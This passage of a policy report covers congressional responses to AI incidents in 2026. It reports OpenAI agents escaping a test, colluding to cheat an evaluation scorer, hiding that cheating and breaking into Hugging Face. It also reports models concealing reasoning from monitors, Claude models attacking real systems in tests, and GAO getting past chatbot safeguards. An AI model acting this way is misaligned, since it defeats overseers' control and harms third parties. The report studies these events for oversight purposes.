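Both bill text and votes are hard to trace to the campaign. Graham's main request was for a permanent legal basis for CAISI, which Jack Clark had already requested before the select committee on China in June 2025. At the June hearing, Magaziner complained that a Republican-led bill to stop sales of advanced chips to China had passed in committee but never reached the House floor, but that dispute predated the campaign.

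The committee did better at sustaining attention. The same subcommittee returned to AI and hacking within six months and took up the harder question of whether the government should be able to insist on seeing a model before its release. Mythos probably prompted this more than the espionage campaign did. In April 2026, Garbarino and Moolenaar also opened a joint investigation into the risks of AI, but it concerned American companies' use of Chinese models, whereas the hackers in 2025 had used an American one.

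## Investigating AI agents that escaped a test: the September 2026 Senate hearing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, whereas people had chosen Claude's targets in the espionage campaign of 2025. On September 9, Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI with detailed questions about the incident, and Hawley held a hearing three weeks later. Outside researchers had read many of the agents' messages and published a long report, which gave his subcommittee evidence that the House did not have when it examined Anthropic's case.

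### What the agents did

OpenAI began the experiments on July 8, according to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. OpenAI gave the agents ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability, and meant each one to work alone. According to Liu, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the Senate that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research puts the number launched at tens of thousands.

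The agents were trying to get a high score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it. The break-in grew out of that effort, and SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the message board was running out of computing budget and passed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others.

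OpenAI had a warning before the Hugging Face incident. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the company's chronology. The first entry on a message board used by the agents dates from May 12. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission, but OpenAI says it did not understand the implications at the time. It rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing in July, and the agents soon had a message board again. They found and used login details for Hugging Face between July 10 and 12.

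Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. OpenAI's security staff did not notice unusual activity until July 19, and they connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agent was its own.

### The letters of September 9

AI executives were demanding more detail within three days of that acknowledgement, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

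Axios reported that Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, complained that the company had "redacted many important details", and called it "reckless" for not taking stronger action once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he also wanted internal communications, technical records and the reasons for the leadership's decisions. Hawley quoted the warnings that Coxon and his colleagues at Anthropic had posted that week, and asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

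Recklessness usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. OpenAI says its staff saw the warning in May but did not understand it, which would be closer to carelessness. The internal messages that Hawley requested could settle which it was, because they should show who heard about the May episode and who approved the July tests.

Partly in response to a new discovery, Blumenthal asked seven questions and asked for answers by September 24. According to the letter from his office, researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal asked when the company learned that its agents might be using other websites, and why it had not disclosed this.

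He also requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. An OpenAI employee had told *Time* magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Blumenthal asked when the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. An answer that gave dates would be the first public evidence of how the committee acts in an emergency.

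The remaining questions mostly concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. The company acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released such a model a few weeks after its agents had evaded monitoring.

OpenAI responded publicly to Hawley with a short statement. In ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), its spokesperson Nate Evans called the incident an important moment for AI safety and pointed to the company's investigation and detailed report. OpenAI gave the same statement in response to Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about its models. Hawley had written because he found the report inadequate,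 so referring him back to it answered none of his questions. In 2024 OpenAI had replied to five senators in nine days, but published accounts record no fuller reply to Hawley and none to Blumenthal, although it may have answered them privately.

### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee met a day before the deadline he had set. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought no money, only a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach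 was serious. The suit gave Altman a reason not to testify, though he may well have refused before the group filed it.

No one testified from Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, or from the company that had run them. Painter came closest to being a direct witness, because METR's staff had studied the agents' transcripts. He stressed that the agents had spent days hiding their cheating and that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had happened, since companies may never report them.

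Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies what it calls scheming, when a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. He argued that AI systems were improving faster than the methods for controlling them. Hobbhahn (2026) cites two figures from Anthropic in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Clark had apparently given the House committee on China the earlier result from the same test. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The first figure comes from a narrow task and the second is Anthropic's measure of itself, but both rose very fast.

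Hobbhahn drew his evidence that control was lagging partly from how models reason. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which people can read to check what the model is doing. Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that humans could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that it had already happened a year earlier. Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was only partly English and that they could not fully follow. He said that nobody had a reliable solution. A developer could train a second model to interpret the first, but people would then have to trust the second model.

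Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, expected misbehaviour to become much harder to notice. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Their reasoning is also becoming less readable, and they are getting so good at hacking that they might alter the records of what they did. Kokotajlo compared the study of AI behaviour to psychology rather than engineering, and thought companies were likely to mistake a patch for a solution.

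Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described an attack by a person misusing AI rather than by a rogue agent. The target was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had taken the simple precaution of changing its default passwords. But Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, which would leave them as exposed to a rogue agent as to a human attacker.

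The table lists what the witnesses proposed and how each proposal bears on the events of July.

| Witness | Proposal | Bearing on the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Painter | More public disclosure of frontier models' capabilities and of incidents | Might have brought the May warning to light |
| Hobbhahn | Independent tests throughout development, stronger monitoring, and reasoning that people can inspect | Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner |
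| Kokotajlo | Much more transparency, and less computing power for AI research | Transparency could expose related incidents; the shift in computing power is aimed at future systems |
| Ohm | Clearer law, with strict liability for injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Strict liability would probably not apply |
| Gaudette | Updated powers to share threat information and a clearer federal contact during attacks | Could help a victim respond |

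Hobbhahn's organisation also markets a monitoring tool, so it could profit if Congress required more monitoring. Still, there is a good argument for the proposal, because OpenAI took two months to discover the attack after its first sign of trouble.

### Whether liability is enough

Hawley mainly proposed that developers pay for the damage their agents cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes this as strict developer liability. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took reasonable care, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the victim must prove that it didn't. This would spare Congress from deciding which precautions are best, since the developer knows most about its own agents and would have a financial reason to control them.

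Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that victims could already try several kinds of claim, including negligence, product liability, and unfair or deceptive practices. Negligence looks promising in this case because OpenAI resumed testing after its staff saw an agent on the message board. But Ohm expected years of "confusing case law" and preferred a clear statute. Criminal law is a worse fit because many offences require proof that a person intended the act, and no person intended to hack Hugging Face.

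Ohm suggested strict liability for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, a narrower rule than Hawley's. The July incident injured nobody, and a company that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, so Hugging Face would still have had to prove negligence under Ohm's rule, but not under Hawley's.

Neither version helps a victim who can't identify the attacker. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent, but the public learned it was OpenAI's when the company came forward. Companies have less reason to come forward if they face automatic liability. Hawley's proposal therefore depends on a duty to disclose incidents, like the one Painter proposed, and on investigators who can check whether companies comply.

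Liability also comes too late for the disasters that worried Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn. A company can pay for a damaged computer system, but not for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. A company that expects an enormous reward for reaching superintelligence first may also treat damages as a business expense. Liability is probably a good remedy for accidents that leave someone alive to sue and a company able to pay, but a poor substitute for safety rules where the harm may be irreversible. Even so, liability would be a large change in policy. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

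### Whether slowing down helps China

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because an American slowdown could give China an advantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause".

Gallego doubted that China would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so closely, pointing out that its government severely restricts the internet and social media. This is a fair objection to the idea that China will accept any risk to win. But censorship governs what the public can see and say, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a private test that the public knew nothing about. A government can be strict about chatbots and still encourage its laboratories to take risks with unreleased models, so Gallego's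 point is weak evidence of how fast Chinese research will go.

Senators had made a different argument about China in August, in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They complained that the administration had suddenly suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, and feared that customers who could not rely on American models would switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, and that the company OpenAI's agents attacked had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. One company's share price is thin evidence. The second example is better because safeguards on American models hindered a company's response to an accident that an American developer had caused.

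That argument is about whether people can use finished models, while Peters and Ernst were discussing how fast companies should develop new ones. A rule could slow research on the next model and leave the current one on sale. Kokotajlo proposed roughly this, so the senators' complaint in August does not count against his plan, though Ernst's objection does.

### How much outsiders could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and it limited the scope by defining the incident as the events of July 7 to 13. Three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure.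 He said METR could investigate only one of the swarms, and compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The investigators were much more positive about their access. Redwood Research says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered questions during an unusually busy period, and calls the exercise an "excellent precedent". METR (2026) says OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps, and that this greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models, which they used to analyse the huge volume of messages. They acknowledged that the models had much worse judgement than human researchers.

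Both accounts can be true. OpenAI seems to have freely shared material from the period it had chosen and restricted access to everything else. That material was enough to establish how the attack on Hugging Face developed, but not how often agents escape, which was Kim's question, or whether managers should have stopped the tests after May, which was Hawley's. Outside researchers are also in a weak position to insist on more, because they need the company's goodwill to be invited back.

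A public investigator could choose its own dates. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies. Congress would have to create it, which could take years. In the meantime, a committee could subpoena the logs and hire technical staff to read them. Hawley, who had asked for the records as a chair, was better placed to pursue this than Blumenthal or the House Democrats who had written in August.

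### Kokotajlo's forecast and the 10% proposal

Kokotajlo's larger concern was automated AI research. He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were starting to train AI to do the rest of the research. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn also thought fully automated AI researchers were possible within two years.

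Kokotajlo put the Hugging Face swarm at about a thousand agents and said that a company that had automated its research would run swarms hundreds of times larger. People now manage AI systems, he said, but in such a company they would be more like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations to understand the company's work. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with what the models proposed. Kokotajlo feared that if agents in such a company pursued a goal of their own, as agents did in July, nobody would notice in time.

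He proposed taking computing power away from this research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested reducing the share to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to safety research and to customers, who would pay lower prices. He said the heads of the leading companies had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet done so in any meaningful way. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Representative Lieu, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" development.

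The proposal would cut the share of a company's computing power used for research from half to a tenth. Because it limits only the share, research computing could return to its original level once the company's total had grown fivefold. If the total doubled every year, that would take about two years and four months. The delay could be valuable if safety research advanced quickly in the meantime, but the limit would not stop automation unless the permitted share kept falling.

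It would also be hard to enforce, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company would decide how to label it. OpenAI loosened its 20% promise to the Superalignment team, which is a discouraging precedent. A regulator would need a definition of AI research and access to the companies' computing records, so Kokotajlo's request for transparency would have to be met first.

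Ernst's objection also applies, because Kokotajlo's example covered two American companies and the limit would not bind their Chinese competitors. Kokotajlo could reply, as Beall did in 2025, that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, but that would persuade only a senator who thought such systems were likely to escape control.

Kokotajlo said that if pacing is real and not just publicity, the trend in progress towards automated research should bend downwards. One such trend, the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic, rose steeply between February and the hearing. But Anthropic publishes that figure voluntarily and could redefine it or stop publishing it.

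### A documented incident against a warning

In September 2024, former OpenAI employee William Saunders could warn the Senate only about what future AI systems might do. Two years later, Painter described agents that had attacked a real company and tried to conceal what they did. The senators had to take Saunders's word for his claim about OpenAI's security, but they had other evidence of the attack. The victim had announced it, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and outside researchers had read transcripts.

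The 2026 panel was weaker on what happens inside a company. Kokotajlo was the only member who had worked at OpenAI, and he had left in April 2024, so nobody on the panel could say from experience why the company restarted its tests in July or what its managers knew. METR's access partly made up for this, but it covered only the agents' behaviour.

The incident also bore out a prediction by METR. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge. The swarm in July was close to that description. A forecast that comes true within months deserves more weight than one nobody can yet check, and it should raise a senator's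 confidence in METR's methods.

The incident is weaker evidence for the largest claims at the hearing. The agents were trying to get a test score, and the test required them to hack, so breaking into a system was a smaller step than it would be for an agent booking flights. OpenAI also identified the agents within days of the attack. These facts are not very reassuring, since the agents ignored the limits of the task and hid what they were doing. But the incident does not show that a more capable system would try to take power, and Hobbhahn's description of the incidents as "warning shots" assumes that a worse one is coming.

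### What changed at OpenAI and in Washington

OpenAI announced substantial changes before the hearing. By September 10 it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its frontier models until it completed security work. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI had also committed to monitoring chains of thought across its advanced training and use of models. Axios reports that the breach led OpenAI to delay the release of a model. Hawley opened his investigation only on September 9, so neither his letter nor his hearing can explain much of these changes. The break-in, the demands from other AI executives, the outside investigation and the House Democrats' letters all came earlier.

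Hawley's questions could still have made the commitments firmer. OpenAI decided for itself when the security work was complete, and outsiders can't confirm that it monitors every chain of thought. The monitoring is also less useful if newer models reveal less of their reasoning, as OpenAI said Astra does. With Altman absent, the senators lost their best chance to get commitments that somebody could check, such as a date for the end of the pause and a standard for the monitoring.

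The testimony added few new facts. METR and Redwood Research had published Painter's most striking figures in August, and OpenAI's chronology was already public. Hawley used the hearing to promote a forthcoming liability bill, but he had wanted to let people sue AI companies since at least 2025. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) shows that House members were already proposing a kill-switch bill and a bill for independent security audits on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Votes were unlikely that autumn whatever the witnesses said. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* judged in September that the chance of passing an AI safety law before the election might be remote.

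Attention lasted into October. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the administration asking for new safety standards and more rigorous tests, including tests of whether models try to escape their test environments, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Two days later, on October 16, agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency advised frontier developers on how to secure those environments. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls this the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It appeared 16 days after the hearing, and agencies rarely finish such a document that quickly, so the incident itself probably prompted the work. The guidance is voluntary, so OpenAI could run the July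 test again without following it.

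## What members can do without a majority

Hawley could hold his September 2026 hearing because he chaired a subcommittee. Democrats chaired no committees in that Congress, so instead of hearings they relied on letters, unofficial panels, private briefings, and requests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. None of these lets a member force an AI company to answer.

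| Tool | Power to compel | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | None | The letter, and the reply if someone publishes it |
| Unofficial panel | None, and speakers take no oath | Perhaps a video, but no official transcript |
| Private briefing | None, and speakers take no oath | Only what participants choose to reveal |
| GAO study | A legal right to federal agencies' records, but seldom to a private company's | A report, usually with replies from the organisations examined |

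Even GAO, which has a right to agency records, cannot always get them. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a review of six agencies in which GAO could not get all the records it needed and two agencies challenged its authority to investigate.

### Three letters from Greg Casar's office

Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led three letters on August 10, 2026. In the first, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Johnson to work with committees to schedule open hearings immediately. The 19 signers wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath and also wanted independent experts to appear. One signer, Delia Ramirez, could not call such a hearing herself, even though she was the ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

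Johnson had already met Altman, one of the proposed witnesses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that Altman came to Washington in June and urged Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. Johnson called their meeting productive and favoured a light-touch framework. House committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang that December, but about chip smuggling.

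Almost all the press coverage went to the letter to Johnson, according to Stanciuc, although it was the only one of the three letters that did not ask a company for information. In the other two, 29 members asked OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints, and 22 members asked Anthropic 17. Both companies had until August 24 to answer.

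The letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) concerned three incidents the company had disclosed on July 30. During hacking tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The first incident happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for months. The members asked whether the company had checked its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

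They also challenged Anthropic's explanation. The company had classed the incidents as failures of the test set-up rather than of alignment, because the models' written reasoning indicated that they thought the internet was simulated. If that is right, the remedy is a properly sealed test. But the members cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour. They asked whether the company had looked for other evidence, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests under different conditions. If a model still attacked when it had strong evidence that the target was real, better test environments would not be enough.

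Another question was how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised environment, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed. The answer would give Congress a count of incidents that may otherwise never become public.

OpenAI replied without providing the logs that Casar wanted. The public learned much more from the reports that the company and its outside investigators published two days after the deadline. The investigators were probably already at work when the letter arrived, so the letter probably had little to do with their findings. A Democratic chair could still use its questions in January by sending the same list to both companies and threatening a subpoena.

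That August, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, sent a letter telling Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause AI development and quoting their own safety pledges (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). The companies were unlikely to comply, so the letter mainly served to publicise his position.

### Five senators and the suspended models

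The administration can also be hard to get answers from. On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about how the government decides to restrict frontier models. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led the letter, which her office announced in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, joined her, and his office announced the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

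The senators' main example was the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including employees inside the United States. The department did not disclose its security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. It then negotiated privately with the department, which lifted the restrictions on June 30. OpenAI had also limited access to a new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

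The suspension came only ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary reviews, so the senators asked which standards and legal powers officials would use, who would make decisions, and how a company could appeal. They wanted to know how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that made a model too dangerous to release. They also asked about changes officials might informally demand under threat of export controls. They urged Congress to create a legal framework and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

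The Justice Department's 2017 opinion treats questions like these from individual members as nonbinding requests. The senators could give the suspension's start and end dates, but only the administration could say what standard it had applied. The letter did bring the issue wider attention. Fortune (2026), for example, reported Gillibrand's warning about losing customers to Chinese models.

Six weeks later, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, requested a classified briefing for all senators, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He wanted senior officials to explain how they tested powerful models, restricted technology transfers to China and prepared for cyberattacks that use AI. His request suggests senators still lacked some of the answers, although it covered more subjects than the August letter.

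### Sanders's panel and private briefing

On April 30, 2026, Sanders held a panel about loss of control over AI. He was the ranking member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, so he could invite experts but not convene an official hearing. The best available account, Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), is an AI-written summary that names only one speaker, the AI researcher David Krueger.

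According to the summary, the panel thought agents working for long periods without supervision were a greater danger than chatbots. Krueger explained that an agent whose goals differ from its developers' may use strategies that people cannot foresee or detect. He said researchers did not know how to make a system reliably pursue the goals they intended, or how to tell when they had failed. Another speaker described a blackmail experiment very similar to the one Clark had described to the House ten months earlier.

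The panel was therefore more useful for explanation than for new facts. Its warning seemed more credible after the Hugging Face incident in July, but without an official transcript, it is hard to tell how specific the speakers' predictions were. The speakers probably also faced less legal risk than witnesses at a committee hearing.

Sanders tried a private meeting next. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reports that he invited senators to a one-hour briefing on September 16. In his invitation he cited Jacob Coxon's resignation and wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions". The three speakers were:

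- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk
- Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident

Before the briefing, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that no AI company was due to speak. The Senate's closed AI Insight Forums in 2023 had included technology executives. Meeting in private would also reduce the pressure to perform for cameras, according to the article. That is plausible, but the choice of speakers made the briefing one-sided, since Hinton and Tegmark had both warned about AI for years. Cotra probably had the most to add, because she had studied the agents' messages and could answer factual questions two weeks before her colleague Chris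 Painter testified at Hawley's hearing.

Sanders billed the briefing as bipartisan but does not seem to have published a list of attending senators, so it is unclear how many Republicans were there. The public learned about the briefing mostly from the speakers. As he left, Hinton said that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Tegmark said that concern was finally breaking through in Washington and called for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that regulates medicines, as Cirrone (2026) reports in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

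A week after the briefing, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the briefing influenced policy, because Sanders had organised it and was already sponsoring a bill to pause AI development. New support from other senators would be stronger evidence, but on September 29 it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

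### GAO's covert tests of chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out how people could misuse commercial AI products. GAO gives requests from ranking members the same standing as those from chairs, so the minority party can use GAO's investigators.

In the spring of 2026, GAO staff secretly ran one test each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, two on attacks meant to cause mass casualties and two on attacks meant to cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack in less than 12 hours. Safeguards were triggered in every test, for example when a chatbot refused a request or a company suspended an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked the results with experts and visited sites. *Senator vows AI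 hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions some mistakes in the plans, but GAO still judged the plans viable.

The tests show that the safeguards could fail, which takes only one failure to prove, but they are weaker evidence of how much AI helps an attacker. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and said the chatbots helped by assembling it in hours rather than weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have to give similar people the same task without a chatbot, and its summary describes no such comparison. The investigators may also have been better than most users at getting around safeguards.

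One company told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third safer suggestions. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as replying that the investigators still got what they were after. Both descriptions can be accurate. If a safeguard failed on 1% of prompts, and each failure were independent, a user who sent 300 prompts would have a 95% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A company that reports only its overall refusal rate can therefore make its product look safer against a persistent attacker than it is.

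Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously. But it said it could not verify GAO's results, and it objected to the comparison between models. It also said it uses several layers of protection because any one of them can fail. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

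All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Outsiders can't easily check this, because GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. GAO had good reason to withhold the prompts, since publishing them could help an attacker. GAO could check the companies' claims by repeating the tests on their current models.

Of the four tools, the GAO request produced the clearest new facts. The letters depended on cooperation from companies or officials, and the panel and briefing relied on experts whose views or findings were mostly public already. GAO's investigators did not need companies' permission because they tested products that anyone could use. The same method would not work on unreleased models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, and it would not show what a company's managers knew. The audit was also slow, running from December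 2025 to October 2026, which was long enough for companies to replace the models GAO had tested.

The report also gave Hassan publicity. It came out on November 18, two weeks after Democrats won the Senate, and she discussed it that day on a conference call with reporters. By then she was in line to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Mascaro reports that she promised to use one of her first hearings in 2027 to examine AI risks and ways to improve safety. As chair, she could have the four companies testify under oath about what they had changed since the spring and compare their answers with a new round of GAO tests.

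## From testimony to bills and votes

Hassan can schedule her hearing in January, but a chair alone cannot turn testimony into law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Some of these bills resemble what witnesses had asked for, but many other people were asking for the same things, so the resemblance alone does not show that the testimony influenced the bills.

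### How to trace a bill to a hearing

Comparing dates is the easiest way to check whether a hearing led to a bill, and it can rule a hearing out. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, 2026, so the testimony Hawley heard on September 30 can't have inspired it. A bill's introduction date is less reliable evidence of what prompted it. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) carries a drafting stamp from 10:56 a.m. on July 22, the morning after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the core of the bill came from a discussion draft that its sponsors had published on June 4.

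Senators who attend a hearing and later sponsor a related bill were not necessarily persuaded by the testimony, because members tend to attend hearings on subjects they already care about. All but one of the senators who heard the bereaved parents testify sponsored the GUARD Act, but the bill's main ideas predated the hearing.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to elicit deception. This wording follows California's SB 53, passed in 2025, almost word for word, although it also resembles the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July and Saunders's warning to the Senate in 2024 that a capable system might mislead its supervisors. The House sponsors made one important change, dropping California's condition that a loss of control counts only if it causes death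 or injury. The federal bill would therefore probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

A link between a hearing and a bill is documented if a sponsor or a drafting record attributes a provision to the testimony, and merely plausible if only the dates, people and content fit. A sponsor's own explanation can therefore settle whether a hearing influenced a bill, although politicians prefer explanations that flatter them. Specific explanations are the most useful. For example, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos moved her to support the June draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

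### The September 2024 hearing and the Hawley-Blumenthal Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, just over a year after they questioned Saunders, Toner, Mitchell and Harris. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers of systems above a threshold of computing power to take part. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations during training, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

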